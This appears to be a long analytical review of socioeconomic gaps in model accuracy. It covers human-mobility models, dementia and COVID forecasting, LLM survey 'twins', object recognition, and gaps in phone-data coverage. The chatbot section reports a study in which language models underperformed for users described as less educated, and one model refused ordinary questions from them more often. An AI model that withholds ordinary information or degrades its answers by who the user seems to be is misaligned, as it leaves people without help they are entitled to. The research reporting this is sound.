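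The predictors, nearly all of them kinds of venue, explained η about as well as they explained ε. In Boston, they accounted for 22% of the variance in η and 21% of the variance in ε. Elsewhere, they accounted for between 18% (New York) and 25% (Seattle and San Francisco) of the variance in η.

Income was the strongest predictor of fit among the neighbourhood characteristics, and the fit was worse where income was lower. For ε, income had the largest negative coefficient in every metropolitan area. For η, it ranked first everywhere except New York and Los Angeles, where it ranked second.

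The relationship is consistent but weak. In Napoli's plot for Boston, none of the coefficients for neighbourhood characteristics is much larger than 0.1 in either direction. On its own, a standardised coefficient of 0.1 would account for about 1% of the variance. The LASSO penalty was very small, so it can't have shrunk a much larger coefficient to this size.

The raw accuracy gap between poorer and richer users could be larger than the regression estimate, because the regression also controls for venues. Even so, knowing that someone lives in a poor neighbourhood probably wouldn't help much in predicting whether the model describes them well.

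In Boston, the five kinds of venue associated with the largest errors (ε) were offices, buildings, roads, factories and motels. People who made more of their visits to American restaurants, department stores, pharmacies, clothes shops or sushi restaurants had smaller errors. Napoli concludes that work-driven routines make people harder for the model to describe, and suggests that richer people fit better because they have more time, money and transport to explore.

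That explanation is plausible, but the study measured neither free time nor household budgets. It also fits office workers less easily, since many of them are well paid. The model seems to be less accurate for people who keep to a few places, a habit that is more common in poorer neighbourhoods but far from confined to them. It may describe a lawyer who goes only to the office and home less accurately than a waiter who tries new places all week.

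### Cars and race

In most metropolitan areas, users from neighbourhoods with more car commuters had a smaller ε but a larger η, so the model was better at describing when they explored and worse at describing how they divided their visits. In Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit, car use made almost no difference to ε. Education mattered only in some areas, where users from better-educated neighbourhoods had smaller errors.

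The results for race are mixed. The tenth of users whom the law fit worst lived in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents, but in Boston race made little difference once the regression included income and the other predictors. A larger white share was associated with a smaller error (ε) in New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and San Francisco, as was a larger Black share in Washington, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Chicago. In cities where the Asian share mattered, a larger share was usually associated with a slightly larger error.

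These results don't contradict the Texas audit, which found lower accuracy for Black users than for white users. The audit compared group averages without controls and tested forecasts of where people would go the following week. The regressions here compare people from neighbourhoods with the same income and the same mix of venues, and measure how well a model describes past movements.

### Worse in dense cities

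Napoli also mapped where the model fits badly. For each census tract, an area of several thousand people, the map shows the number of residents among the tenth of users the model fits best, minus the number among the tenth it fits worst. This difference tended to be lower in denser tracts. Its correlation with the logarithm of population density was −0.41 in Boston, −0.37 in Dallas and Philadelphia, and −0.23 in New York and San Francisco. The users the model fits worst were concentrated in and around the city, and those it fits best were concentrated in the suburbs and beyond. In the very centre, the two groups were about equally common.

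The model describes urban movement but works better outside cities, which Napoli points out is awkward. Napoli attributes the pattern to income, because richer Americans tend to live away from city centres.

Density could instead be what makes the model fit badly, and poorer people would then have larger errors because more of them live in dense areas. The regression can't separate the two explanations because its ten neighbourhood characteristics do not include density.

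Density could matter simply because of how the researchers identified venues. They looked for a venue within 200 metres of each stop. A suburban factory may be the only venue in that range, but a city block can have dozens. If the method picks the wrong one, a clerk's hundredth visit to an office can be recorded as a first visit to the café downstairs and wrongly counted as an exploration. How often this happened is unknown, but it would affect rich and poor residents of a dense area alike.

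New York offers a partial check on whether density explains the income pattern, because many of its densest neighbourhoods are rich. If density were the whole explanation, the pattern should weaken or reverse there. It does weaken for η, where income drops to second among the neighbourhood characteristics, but for ε income is still the strongest. Density is therefore unlikely to explain everything. Adding it to the regression would be a better test and easy to do.

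### Other explanations for the income result

Part of the income result could come from the chance baseline, which is higher for people who explore rarely. If people in poorer neighbourhoods explored less, they would have higher scores for this reason alone.

In discussing the study's limits, Napoli writes that it controlled for this. The comparison of bursty and steady explorers did so, because it compared users with similar values of ρ. But ρ is not among the predictors listed for the income regression. The regression for ε controls for the number of places a person visited but not the number of visits, and ρ depends on both. Two users who each visited 50 places have the same value for that control, even if one made 100 visits and the other 500.

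This omission probably does not account for the whole income result. In *mobility patterns influence how we experience income segregation in our cities*, an interview published by the MIT Media Lab about the earlier analysis of the same phone data, Moro said that explorers live in areas with very different incomes. Whether someone went to cinemas, coffee shops or ramen restaurants was a better indicator of their tendency to explore than their income was. The regression includes this kind of information, so it controls for exploration indirectly. Still, Napoli and colleagues had already simulated a counterpart for every user, and they could have removed the problem almost completely by subtracting the counterpart's error from the user's own before running the regression.

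Another problem is that the count of places starts at zero when the data start, so even a user's home and the office where they have worked for ten years are counted as new. A person with a fixed routine will "discover" five or six familiar places within days. For the user with 50 places in 500 visits, the model gives an expected wait of 5 visits before the second place, although the real wait would probably be 1. This registers in the score as a burst of exploration. The error is largest for people with strong routines, because their expected waits are the longest.

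The formula is also unreliable at first for the people most inclined to explore. Some Boston users have a ρ of about 1.4, which puts their probability of exploring above 1 until they have visited five places.

The start of the record can't explain all the bursts. If most bursts consisted of places people already knew, workplaces would often appear in them, and Napoli found that they rarely do. But the start of the record may explain some of the poor fit for people with work-driven routines. Researchers could measure how much by leaving the first month out of the scores while still using it to identify places each person already knew.

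The income figure is only the median of a user's neighbourhood. *Hidden patterns of urban mixing across five global cities* (Fan, Loo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this substitution can affect a different measurement, how much people of different status mix. It used travel surveys of more than 200,000 residents of Boston, Chicago, Hong Kong, London and São Paulo. Inferring status from neighbourhoods gave a result 16% lower than using people's own answers. The error for an accuracy gap could be larger or smaller, and in either direction. Surveys like these could help estimate that error if they followed people for long enough, because they record both a person's trips and that person's own income. A diary of one or two days would be too short to measure how someone explores.

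Napoli accepts that the study doesn't show that low income causes a bad fit, and that caution is right, especially for claims about individuals. The safest reading is that the law fits users from poorer neighbourhoods somewhat worse, partly because of working routines and perhaps also because of density and the way the scores are built.

### Describing and forecasting

The study tested how well the model fits, not how well it forecasts, because the researchers compared the model with the same six months of visits they used to estimate each user's ρ.

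Many people whom the law describes badly, such as factory workers with a fixed routine, might be easier to forecast. Song and colleagues similarly write that people are predictable partly because of daily rhythms and other regularities missing from their model. The Italian research institute FBK (2025) reports that artificial intelligence already predicts routine movements well but is less reliable when people depart from their routines. If so, a forecasting program could do well on a factory worker's weekdays and badly on an occasional Saturday spent visiting new shops. Whether it would do worse overall for poorer people depends on how many routine and unusual days they have.

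The published version of the study is more careful on this point than the 2024 version. The 2024 abstract concluded that emphasising population-wide models can propagate socioeconomic inequalities, while the published abstract concludes that relying on them "may lead to uneven predictive performance across socioeconomic groups". The published version also describes the habits of badly fitted users as not fully captured by the model's assumptions, rather than as contradicting them. The main findings are the same, including the role of income and the poorer fit in dense areas. Even so, the study makes uneven predictive performance plausible but does not measure it.

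A model that describes people badly can still do harm when planners use it to simulate people instead of making forecasts for them. *Data-driven generation of spatio-temporal routines in human mobility* describes a simulation in which an artificial person readily visits new places at first and later moves mainly among known ones, with the model's probabilities determining each step. An epidemic simulation built this way would spread a factory worker's visits to new shops over several weeks, even if the real worker made them all on one Saturday. If the worker is infectious only that week, the simulated outbreak could differ a great deal from the real one. The same mistake might hardly matter for planning a bus network's total capacity over a year, because the number of visits would still be right.

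## Evidence from health, images, language models and simulated survey respondents

The mobility study tested how well a model describes past behaviour. Research in other fields comes closer to testing how well models work in use. Some studies compare forecasts of illness with what happened later, or simulated survey answers with people's real ones. Others measure quality of service, meaning how well a product such as a chatbot works for different users. Most find lower accuracy for poorer or less educated people, but many of the gaps are small or uncertain, and in some cases accuracy is higher for these groups.

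### Predicting dementia

Liu and colleagues compared housing-based and neighbourhood measures of status in their study of four standard prediction methods: random forest, logistic regression, support vector machine and naïve Bayes. Each model used a patient's age, sex and five years of diagnoses to predict whether the patient would develop dementia in the following year. The researchers trained the models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, so the errors come from predictions about patients whose data were not used to train them.

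They did this separately for two cohorts from Olmsted County, Minnesota. The smaller cohort had 3,041 participants in a study of ageing, all of whom had taken detailed cognitive tests. The larger had 19,572 residents, and the researchers used diagnosis codes in medical records to identify who had dementia.

The measure of error was the balanced error rate, the average of the share of dementia cases a model misses and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a model that labelled everyone healthy would be right about 78% of the smaller cohort. Its balanced error rate would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin, because it would miss every case.

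The table shows how many percentage points higher the balanced error rate was for low-status people than for others. A minus sign means it was lower. HOUSES is the housing-based index, and the national and state indexes rank neighbourhoods by deprivation.

| | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Naïve Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cohort, HOUSES, everyone | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
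| Smaller cohort, HOUSES, men | 10.8 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 18.0 |
| Smaller cohort, HOUSES, women | −5.2 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −0.4 |
| Larger cohort, national index, everyone | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Larger cohort, state index, everyone | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −2.2 |

With men and women combined, the models' error was higher for low-status people in 19 of the study's 20 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 20 independent comparisons would provide, because the four models made predictions for the same patients, and the two cohorts come from the same county and may share some people.

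In the smaller cohort, the support vector machine did barely better than chance for both groups, with a balanced error rate of 46% for higher-status people and 47% for low-status people. The small gap between them is therefore not a sign of fairness. Naïve Bayes did worse than chance for low-status men, with an error of 57%.

The differences between men and women in the smaller cohort did not recur in the larger one. In the smaller cohort, all four models were more accurate for low-status women than for other women when HOUSES was the measure of status. In the larger cohort, low-status women had higher errors in seven of eight comparisons. For men, naïve Bayes's 18-point gap against the low-status group became a small advantage for that group. The larger cohort had no HOUSES scores, so the change of measure could explain some of this, but so could chance. The smaller cohort's test set probably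 contained only about 22 low-status men with dementia. If a model missed two more of them, the balanced error rate for low-status men would rise by 4 to 5 points.

Liu and colleagues mark nearly all of their differences as statistically significant, but their own confidence intervals do not support this. The support vector machine's error was 45% (interval 12% to 67%) for men in the most deprived neighbourhoods by the national index, and 44% (40% to 48%) for other men. They mark this difference of about one percentage point as significant, most likely because their tests treated the 1,000 bootstrap values for each group as 1,000 separate observations.

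The gaps are uncertain even in the larger cohort, which gives narrower intervals. For the random forest and the state index, the published intervals imply a gap between about −2 and 5 points. The study therefore suggests, but does not firmly establish, that the models forecast dementia slightly less well for low-status people.

Part of the gap in the larger cohort may also come from the medical records. Liu and colleagues note that poorer people with dementia may never get a diagnosis. This should mainly inflate false alarms, though they expect it to inflate the share of cases that the models appear to miss. If a model correctly predicts dementia in an undiagnosed person, the prediction looks like a false alarm when checked against the records, while a prediction of no dementia looks correct. The smaller cohort largely avoids this problem because the researchers assessed the participants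 themselves.

To illustrate a gap of 6.9 points, Liu and colleagues calculate that a model would misclassify 69 more of 1,000 low-status patients than of 1,000 others. That is true only if half the patients have dementia, because the balanced error rate gives sick and healthy people equal weight. In ordinary screening most patients are healthy, so the number would depend mainly on false alarms, which the published tables do not separate from missed cases.

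### What rebalancing did

Low-status people were a minority in both cohorts, so Liu and colleagues also tried adding artificial low-status patients to the training data. Their method creates each one by combining a real patient's data with data from similar patients. They added enough to make the two status groups the same size, kept the share of dementia cases the same, and did not change the test data.

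The study reports the result as a relative gap, which is the gap divided by the higher-status group's error. In the smaller cohort, balancing by HOUSES reduced the relative gap between HOUSES groups from 8.1% to 2.2% for the random forest and from 17.6% to 3.8% for naïve Bayes. Balancing by a measure brought the gap on that measure closer to zero in nearly every case, and in some cases low-status people ended up with the lower error.

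This often made the models slightly less accurate overall. But balancing by HOUSES in the smaller cohort reduced errors for both status groups with every model except the random forest.

Balancing the training data by one measure could widen the gap by another. When the researchers balanced the random forest's training data by HOUSES, the relative gap by the national index rose from 8% to 25%. When they balanced by the state index, it went to −30%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fix for one definition of low status may not help people who are poor by another. The warning is sensible, but these changes are weak evidence for it because the smaller cohort's test set had only about 39 people from the most deprived neighbourhoods by the national index, about ten of whom had dementia. The researchers also did not test whether any of the changes from rebalancing were larger than chance would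 produce.

Breakdowns like these are also hard to find for medical software already on sale. A 2026 review of commercial AI for radiology, described in Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, found that published reports include too little information on patients' demographics and the software's performance in each group to estimate bias. The review covers demographic groups in general, not income specifically.

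### Forecasting COVID-19 in richer and poorer counties

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used phone location data to forecast infections. Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2022), in *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, tested two such models on American counties. One was a linear regression that used changes in movement over the previous three weeks, and the other was a time series model that combined past case numbers with movement. Erfani and Frias-Martinez refitted both models every day and compared their forecasts with the cases reported one and seven days later.

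The average error was between 10% and 20% for next-day forecasts and between 30% and 40% for forecasts a week ahead. Erfani and Frias-Martinez then ranked counties by error and by average household income, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It was −0.13 for next-day forecasts with both models, and −0.08 or −0.09 for forecasts a week ahead. Errors tended to be smaller in richer counties, and the same was true of the monthly averages throughout the study. But the relationship is very weak, since a correlation of −0.13 means that income accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the error rankings.

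A county's rurality mattered more, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.21. Erfani and Frias-Martinez looked at each characteristic separately, so their results do not show whether income would still matter among equally rural counties.

Measuring error as a percentage could also explain some of the pattern. Chance alone produces larger percentage errors where there are few cases, and many poor American counties are rural and have small populations.

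Erfani and Frias-Martinez suspect that phone data capture too little about poorer and older people. They argue that the cause is probably the data rather than the models, because two different models show the same pattern. But both models used the same case counts, error measure and phone data, so any of these could be responsible. A model without phone data would be a better comparison. If its errors were just as unequal, the phone data would not be the cause.

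The study also provides no evidence about individuals, since a rich county can contain many poor people. And percentage error doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low. Erfani and Frias-Martinez rightly worry most about forecasts that are too low, which could leave a county with too few resources.

### Simulated survey respondents

If market researchers want to replace survey participants with digital twins, the twins have to imitate everyone about equally well. Peng and colleagues tested twins of 1,784 Americans, made by giving the language model GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking and preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Because the questions were new to the twins, the studies tested them on held-out answers.

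Peng and colleagues repeated the exercise with less personal information to see how much that information helped. They also calculated the correlation between people's and their twins' answers to each question, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
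| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins beat random answers by about 0.12, but almost all of that improvement came from the model's predictions of how people answer in general. Adding all the researchers' information about a person raised accuracy by only 0.014. The difference between the full twins and those given 14 facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

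Correlation improved more, and it can rise even when the errors stay the same size. Suppose one person answers 2 on a seven-point scale and another answers 4. If both of their twins answer 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but their answers are now in the right order.

Twins tended to be more accurate for richer and better-educated people, and this finding does not depend on neighbourhood statistics because participants reported their own income and education. The size of the difference is unclear because Peng and colleagues show it only in partial dependence plots and give no figure in the text or the supplement. Values read off the plots would be adjusted differences, not the unadjusted gap between richer and poorer participants.

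Peng and colleagues call this representation bias and suggest that better-educated people may be better represented in the text used to train language models. That may be right, but two of their other findings point to different explanations.

On questions with a correct answer, the simulated twins tended to show perfect knowledge, while the human participants did not. If better-educated people answer more of these questions correctly, their twins will match them more often, even if the model is no better at imitating better-educated people.

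The other is that the twins' answers were too similar to each other, varying less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin that stays close to the typical answer will be more accurate for people who give typical answers. This would fit the finding that twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. If richer participants gave typical answers more often, this could also produce an income gap.

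Peng and colleagues could check this with the answers they already have from the model without any personal information. If those answers are also closer to richer people's answers, and by the same amount, then the gap comes from the model's default answers and not from how it uses personal information. Researchers could also calculate the correlation separately among richer and poorer participants, to see whether the twins' answers are less accurate at distinguishing poorer people from one another.

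GPT-4.1's results were weak, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on participants' earlier answers did not do significantly better overall. This comparison does not show whether the income gap would be the same with these models.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, had more success with twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. They built the twins using three smaller models that anyone can download, and tested them on 183 questions whose answers the models had not been given. The best accuracy was 0.788, and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the correlation for the American twins.

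Personal information also helped much more, raising one model's accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the American study. Some of the difference probably arises because many of the questions concern work, housing and family circumstances. Hundreds of facts about someone's life make it easier to infer whether they rent their home than how they will react to an unfamiliar advertisement.

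Kinzinger and Hartmann found that some of the problems in the American study did not recur. One model's twins, for example, gave answers that varied about as much as the human answers. But they did not check whether twins are more accurate for richer or better-educated people, so their results are not evidence that the gap has disappeared.

One of their results suggests who might gain from better twins. They divided the questions by how well the model did without any personal information. Using the full set of answers instead of basic demographic facts raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest third. The hard questions were those where people's answers often differed from the obvious one. If poorer people give unusual answers more often, more detailed information should help their twins most. Nobody seems to have tested this,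 although the German survey records income, which would make the test easy.

### Recognising objects in poorer homes

Image recognition provides some of the clearest evidence of unequal quality of service, though this evidence is now several years old. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things, such as soap, spices and toothbrushes, in homes around the world. Each photograph comes with the country and the household's monthly consumption, adjusted for price differences, so researchers can use a household's own economic position instead of a neighbourhood average.

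*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on photographs of 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial systems from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was trained only on public data. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and human annotators counted the system as correct if any guess matched the label.

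Accuracy was about 10% lower on photographs from households with less than $50 a month than on those from households with more than $3,500. All six systems showed this pattern. For example, every system's top prediction for a photograph of soap from a Nepalese home with $288 a month was "food". For a photograph of soap from a British home with $1,890 a month, several systems' predictions included a sink or a bathroom.

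Differences between countries were larger than the difference between the richest and poorest households. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Because most of the poorest homes are in poor countries, it is harder to tell whether income itself matters. DeVries and colleagues report additional results suggesting that it does. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) found that the performance of a newer model, CLIP, also varied with income on Dollar Street. It cites the collection's creators, who noticed that homes seem to look different mainly because of income, and not necessarily because of country.

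The number of photographs makes the 2019 result look more precise than it is. Each income band contained about 2,400 photographs, but precision depends on the number of homes. There were 264 homes in total, so each band probably had only a few dozen. The photographers also set out to illustrate life at different incomes, not to draw a random sample of households.

Some of the errors may be faults in the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels things by what people use them for, so a pot that keeps food cool in a poor home can be labelled "refrigerator". A system that correctly calls it a pot is then marked wrong. DeVries and colleagues mention this problem but do not say how much of the gap it explains. They also used only annotators based in the United States, which they believe had very little effect.

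*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) investigates what makes the photographs harder. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 photographs with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and recorded how it differed, for example in the object's pose, size or style, or because something blocked the view. Researchers can use such labels to check whether the gap disappears among photographs with the same features, as it did among people with the same working hours in the shift-work example.

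The 10% figure describes systems available in February 2019. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the gap could have shrunk as systems approached full accuracy. It could also have grown in relative terms. If error rates fell from 20% to 2% in rich homes and from 30% to 6% in poor ones, the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 4, but the error rate in poor homes would go from 1.5 times the rate in rich homes to 3 times.

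### Chatbots and less educated users

A chatbot can give some people worse answers than others to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) examined how language models' answers change with a user's education, command of English and country of origin. The researchers described the user to the model, then asked it questions with known answers.

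All the models tested did worse, to some degree, for users with less education or weaker English. The drops were largest for users with both disadvantages. They were much smaller for users from outside the United States who had more formal education, so being foreign seems to have mattered mostly when combined with little schooling.

Describing users instead of recruiting them keeps the questions the same, so the difference must come from how the model responds to the description. Comparing real users would show this less clearly, because people with different schooling ask about different things and phrase their questions differently. The result shows what can happen when a model has information about a user's education. Most people don't begin a conversation by stating their qualifications, though, so it doesn't measure how much worse the answers to less educated people are in everyday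 use. That gap could be smaller, because the model often lacks the information, or larger, because unclear questions may also lead to worse answers.

Education is also the study's only direct measure of socioeconomic status, so the results don't show whether a model would give worse answers to a poor graduate than to a rich one.

The models date from 2024, and current ones answer factual questions much more reliably. Any gap on easy questions should therefore be smaller now, but a description of the user may still affect the answers to hard ones. The experiment would be cheap to repeat because it needs no human participants.

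One of the models, Anthropic's Claude, also withheld information from less educated users more often. Researchers who leave refusals out when they calculate accuracy can miss the effect of this. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 out of 100 questions for graduates and gets 76 right, but answers only 80 out of 100 for people who left school early and gets 64 right. For both groups, 80% of its answers are correct, but the early school leavers get 12 fewer correct answers. A refusal may be better than a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine, but on an ordinary question about science or history, it just leaves the less educated user with less information.

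## Who is missing from the data

A researcher can calculate a model's error for someone only if there is a record of what that person did. The accuracy gaps described so far therefore leave out people without such records, however badly a model works for them.

### Four ways to be unrepresented

Suppose a city plans its buses with a model built on phone location data. A pensioner has no smartphone, so she isn't in the data. A cleaner has one but switches off mobile data to save money, so it records few of his trips. A factory worker's phone records all her trips, but the model describes them badly. A student's phone records all his trips too, and the model describes them well, but the planners care mostly about suburban commuters, and he has no say in how they use the results.

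All four residents could be called unrepresented, but in different ways. The pensioner does not appear in the data, which is a lack of coverage. The cleaner contributes few records, which is low data production. The factory worker has a high per-user error, like the phone users whom the EPR model fits worst. The student lacks influence, which no measure of accuracy can detect. A better model would help the factory worker but not the pensioner, and better data would not help the student.

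A model can have equal errors for everyone in the data and still leave out the poorest people. Imagine a city of 1,000 adults:

| | Adults | In the phone data | Bus trips a week, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer residents | 800 | 800 | 1 |
| Poor residents with smartphones | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Poor residents without smartphones | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The model's average error is 10% for both richer and poorer users, so an audit finds no accuracy gap. The 900 people in the data make 1,200 bus trips a week. If the city scales this up to 1,000 adults, it expects 1,333 trips, but the actual number is 2,200.

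Who is missing depends on the source of the data. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources with the census in all 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Data pooled from many phone apps covered larger, wealthier and better-connected places more fully. Facebook's data covered a far larger share of the population, and its coverage was much more even across municipalities. The Gini index, which is 0 when coverage is equal everywhere and approaches 1 when it is concentrated in one place, was 0.28 for the pooled apps and 0.12 for Facebook.

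Some neighbourhoods are missing from the data entirely. *Planning for isolation?* (2026), a study of movement in Brasília, had data from 357,901 phone users, but more than a quarter of the populated census tracts contained none of their homes. Richer tracts had somewhat more users per resident.

### From 14.3 million phones to 1.5 million

Researchers then remove many of the people who do appear. The American data that Napoli and colleagues used began with 14.3 million phones in 11 metropolitan areas and ended with 1.5 million:

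| Phones left | Rule for staying in | People likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | More than 2,000 recorded locations in six months | Visitors, and residents whose phones report rarely |
| 3.6 million | An identifiable home area, with at least 10 nights spent there | People with no stable home or with irregular shifts |
| 1.9 million | A visit to a venue on the researchers' list | People who go mainly to unlisted places |
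| 1.5 million | Not in the fifth of users with the fewest different places (at least 11 needed) | People who keep to a few places |

The table follows the order in *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities*, which first described the data. Napoli and colleagues put the 10-night rule one step later, so the rule may account for some of the fall to 1.9 million.

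The first rule removed 69% of the phones but less than 5% of the recorded locations. The phones it removed averaged about 330 locations each, or roughly two a day over the six months, while those it kept averaged about 15,000. The rule was meant to exclude phones that were only briefly in the area, but a count of locations can't distinguish a tourist from a resident with an old phone and a small data allowance.

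Many of the removed phones probably belonged to visitors. *Complete Trip* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) started with 14.8 million devices seen during 2020 in six Utah counties with about 2.6 million residents. In a typical month, about two-thirds of the active devices appeared on just one day. So it would be wrong to count all 9.8 million phones lost at the first step in the American data as missing residents.

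The home rule is more clearly a problem for poor people, because it excludes anyone who is homeless or moves between relatives. The original study also lists night workers among those excluded, but some of them may have been included with their workplace recorded as their home.

The venue rule removed nearly half of the remaining users. The list of venues came from Foursquare's directory, and the original study kept only those that more than 20 people in the data had visited. A corner shop whose customers mostly lack smartphones could therefore drop off the list, and the data would then also lose visits by its few customers who do have smartphones.

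It's less clear that the last rule affects poor people more. In the American data, people's tendency to explore was almost unrelated to the demographics of their neighbourhood. But *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (Ferres and Gauvin, 2026) found that the lowest-status phone users in Santiago, Chile, visited about 16% fewer places than the highest-status users in the same part of the city. The rule also removes people with very settled routines. The EPR model tends to fit these people badly, so Napoli and colleagues may have understated how common a bad fit is.

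The 11 metropolitan areas had 83.5 million residents, so the final 1.5 million users are under 2% of the population. The sample is not random, because each rule selects people by how they live or how they use their phones. A random sample of this size would be more than enough.

### Unequal numbers of records

Users who pass every filter still contribute very different amounts of data. In *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025), den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara counted the location records of about 2 million phone users in the ten largest American cities from April 2019. In New York, a fifth of the users produced about 60% of the records, or about six times as many per person as the other users.

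The Gini index for records was 0.54 in New York and 0.60 in Philadelphia, compared with 0.55 and 0.53 for income. The study describes data as being as unequally distributed as wealth, but it compares records with income, and wealth is usually much more unequal than either.

People who produce many records go to different places from people who produce few. The tenth of New York users who produced the most records made fewer trips in Manhattan and more on Staten Island than the tenth who produced the fewest. A planner who added up the records would give Staten Island too much weight.

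Den Nijs and colleagues predicted the median number of records per user in each census tract from the tract's demographics, to see who produces less data. High poverty lowered the prediction by up to 13% in New York, 14.5% in Phoenix and 4.9% in San Jose, relative to the median tract. A large share of Black residents lowered it by up to 16.4% in Los Angeles but only 1.4% in San Jose. Tracts with many graduates had more records per user in nine of the cities and fewer in New York. The model's predictions were usually worse for cities it was not trained on, so a correction that works in one city may fail in another.

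These differences between tracts are much smaller than the sixfold difference between users, so most of the inequality is probably between people who live in similar neighbourhoods. Some of it may be related to individual income, which tract statistics don't show.

*Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling* found a similar imbalance in 2021. In Sierra Leone, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Iraq, the richest fifth of phone customers produced about half of all recorded trips, somewhat less than the top fifth's share of records in New York. In Sierra Leone, the richest fifth had 589 million recorded trips and the poorest fifth had 47 million. Part of this imbalance comes from the study's use of airtime spending to measure wealth. The study argues that richer people don't simply travel more, citing research in Colombia and France that found no link between status and distance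 travelled. This research only partly supports the argument, because people can cover the same distance in fewer trips.

The researchers then tried to correct the imbalance. They resampled the trips so that each fifth of customers contributed the same number, scaled up the results to include people who weren't customers, and used a model of the poorest fifth's movements to fill in districts with no data. In simulations with the corrected data, an epidemic reached Sierra Leone's districts six days earlier on average, and up to 16 days earlier in some. In Iraq the average arrival time hardly changed. The Sierra Leone result shows how much a forecast can depend on whose trips it uses, but the corrected forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows the true movements.

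Post-stratification, which reweights a sample until its groups have the same shares as in the population, can partly correct for unequal data production. Giving each person or income group equal weight stops heavy phone users from dominating the totals, so Den Nijs and colleagues go too far when they argue that post-stratification can't fix the problem. But reweighting can't restore missing trips. If a woman goes from home to a clinic and then to a market, and her phone records only home and the market, doubling her weight gives more weight to a record that omits the clinic visit.

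### Reweighting in Santiago

Ferres and Gauvin used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a more elaborate form of reweighting that political scientists developed to estimate local opinion from national surveys. They wanted to estimate the average radius of gyration, which measures how far a person's recorded locations typically are from their centre. Their call records covered May to July 2016 and came from a company with about a third of the Chilean mobile market.

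The first step is a regression that predicts the logarithm of the radius from a person's socioeconomic group, gender and *comuna* (one of 47 municipalities), and from the month and whether the day is a weekday. The regression is "multilevel" because it pulls the estimate for a comuna with few users towards the average for all comunas, much as empirical Bayes does for small groups.

The second step divides the population into about 3,300 cells, one for each combination of census district, socioeconomic group and gender. The corrected average is

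Σ (N × predicted radius) / Σ N,

where N is the number of residents in a cell according to the census. The advantage over simple weighting is that a cell with two phone users doesn't depend entirely on the habits of those two people.

| Socioeconomic group | Share of users | Share of population | Raw average (km) | Corrected average (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC1 (highest) | 14.4% | 31.1% | 27.4 | 20.2 |
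| C2 | 23.1% | 15.7% | 25.2 | 21.9 |
| C3 | 26.7% | 25.0% | 24.0 | 21.5 |
| D | 30.0% | 23.6% | 23.1 | 19.6 |
| E (lowest) | 5.7% | 4.6% | 21.5 | 14.4 |
| Everyone | | | 24.2 | 20.2 |

The overall average falls by 17%, but this figure doesn't measure how much the unrepresentative sample distorted the average. Correcting the mix of socioeconomic groups can't explain the fall. Weighting the raw group averages by population shares raises the overall average slightly, from 24.2 km to 24.9 km, because the group with the largest radius was under-represented. Correcting for where people live may explain some of the fall, but Ferres and Gauvin acknowledge that another part comes from the logarithms. Averaging logarithms and converting back gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average. For two people with radii of 5 and 45 km, the ordinary average is 25 km and the geometric mean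 is 15 km.

The phone company classified its users by salary, while the population shares come from a census-based index of small areas, so someone who is ABC1 by the index could be C2 by salary. This mismatch may explain why the richest group appears to be the most under-represented in the table. The table is therefore weak evidence against assuming that the poor are always the ones missing. In a separate regression, Ferres and Gauvin found the opposite pattern, with lower coverage in districts with more low-income residents.

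Most researchers don't know their users' incomes. When Ferres and Gauvin removed socioeconomic group and gender from the model and relied on the comuna, the estimate for the lowest group rose from 14.4 to 18.2 km. Using geography alone therefore missed about half of the correction for the poorest people.

### People nobody observed

All reweighting assumes that the people observed in a group resemble those who weren't. In the city of 1,000 adults, the 100 poor residents with smartphones have to stand for all 200 poor residents, so each gets a weight of 2. The estimate becomes

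800 × 1 + 100 × 2 × 4 = 1,600 bus trips.

The weighted estimate of 1,600 is better than 1,333 but still far below the true 2,200, because the weighting counts people without smartphones as taking 4 trips a week instead of 10. Adding more smartphone owners to the sample would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. MRP has the same limit, because although it can produce an estimate for a group with no observed members, it derives that estimate from data on other people.

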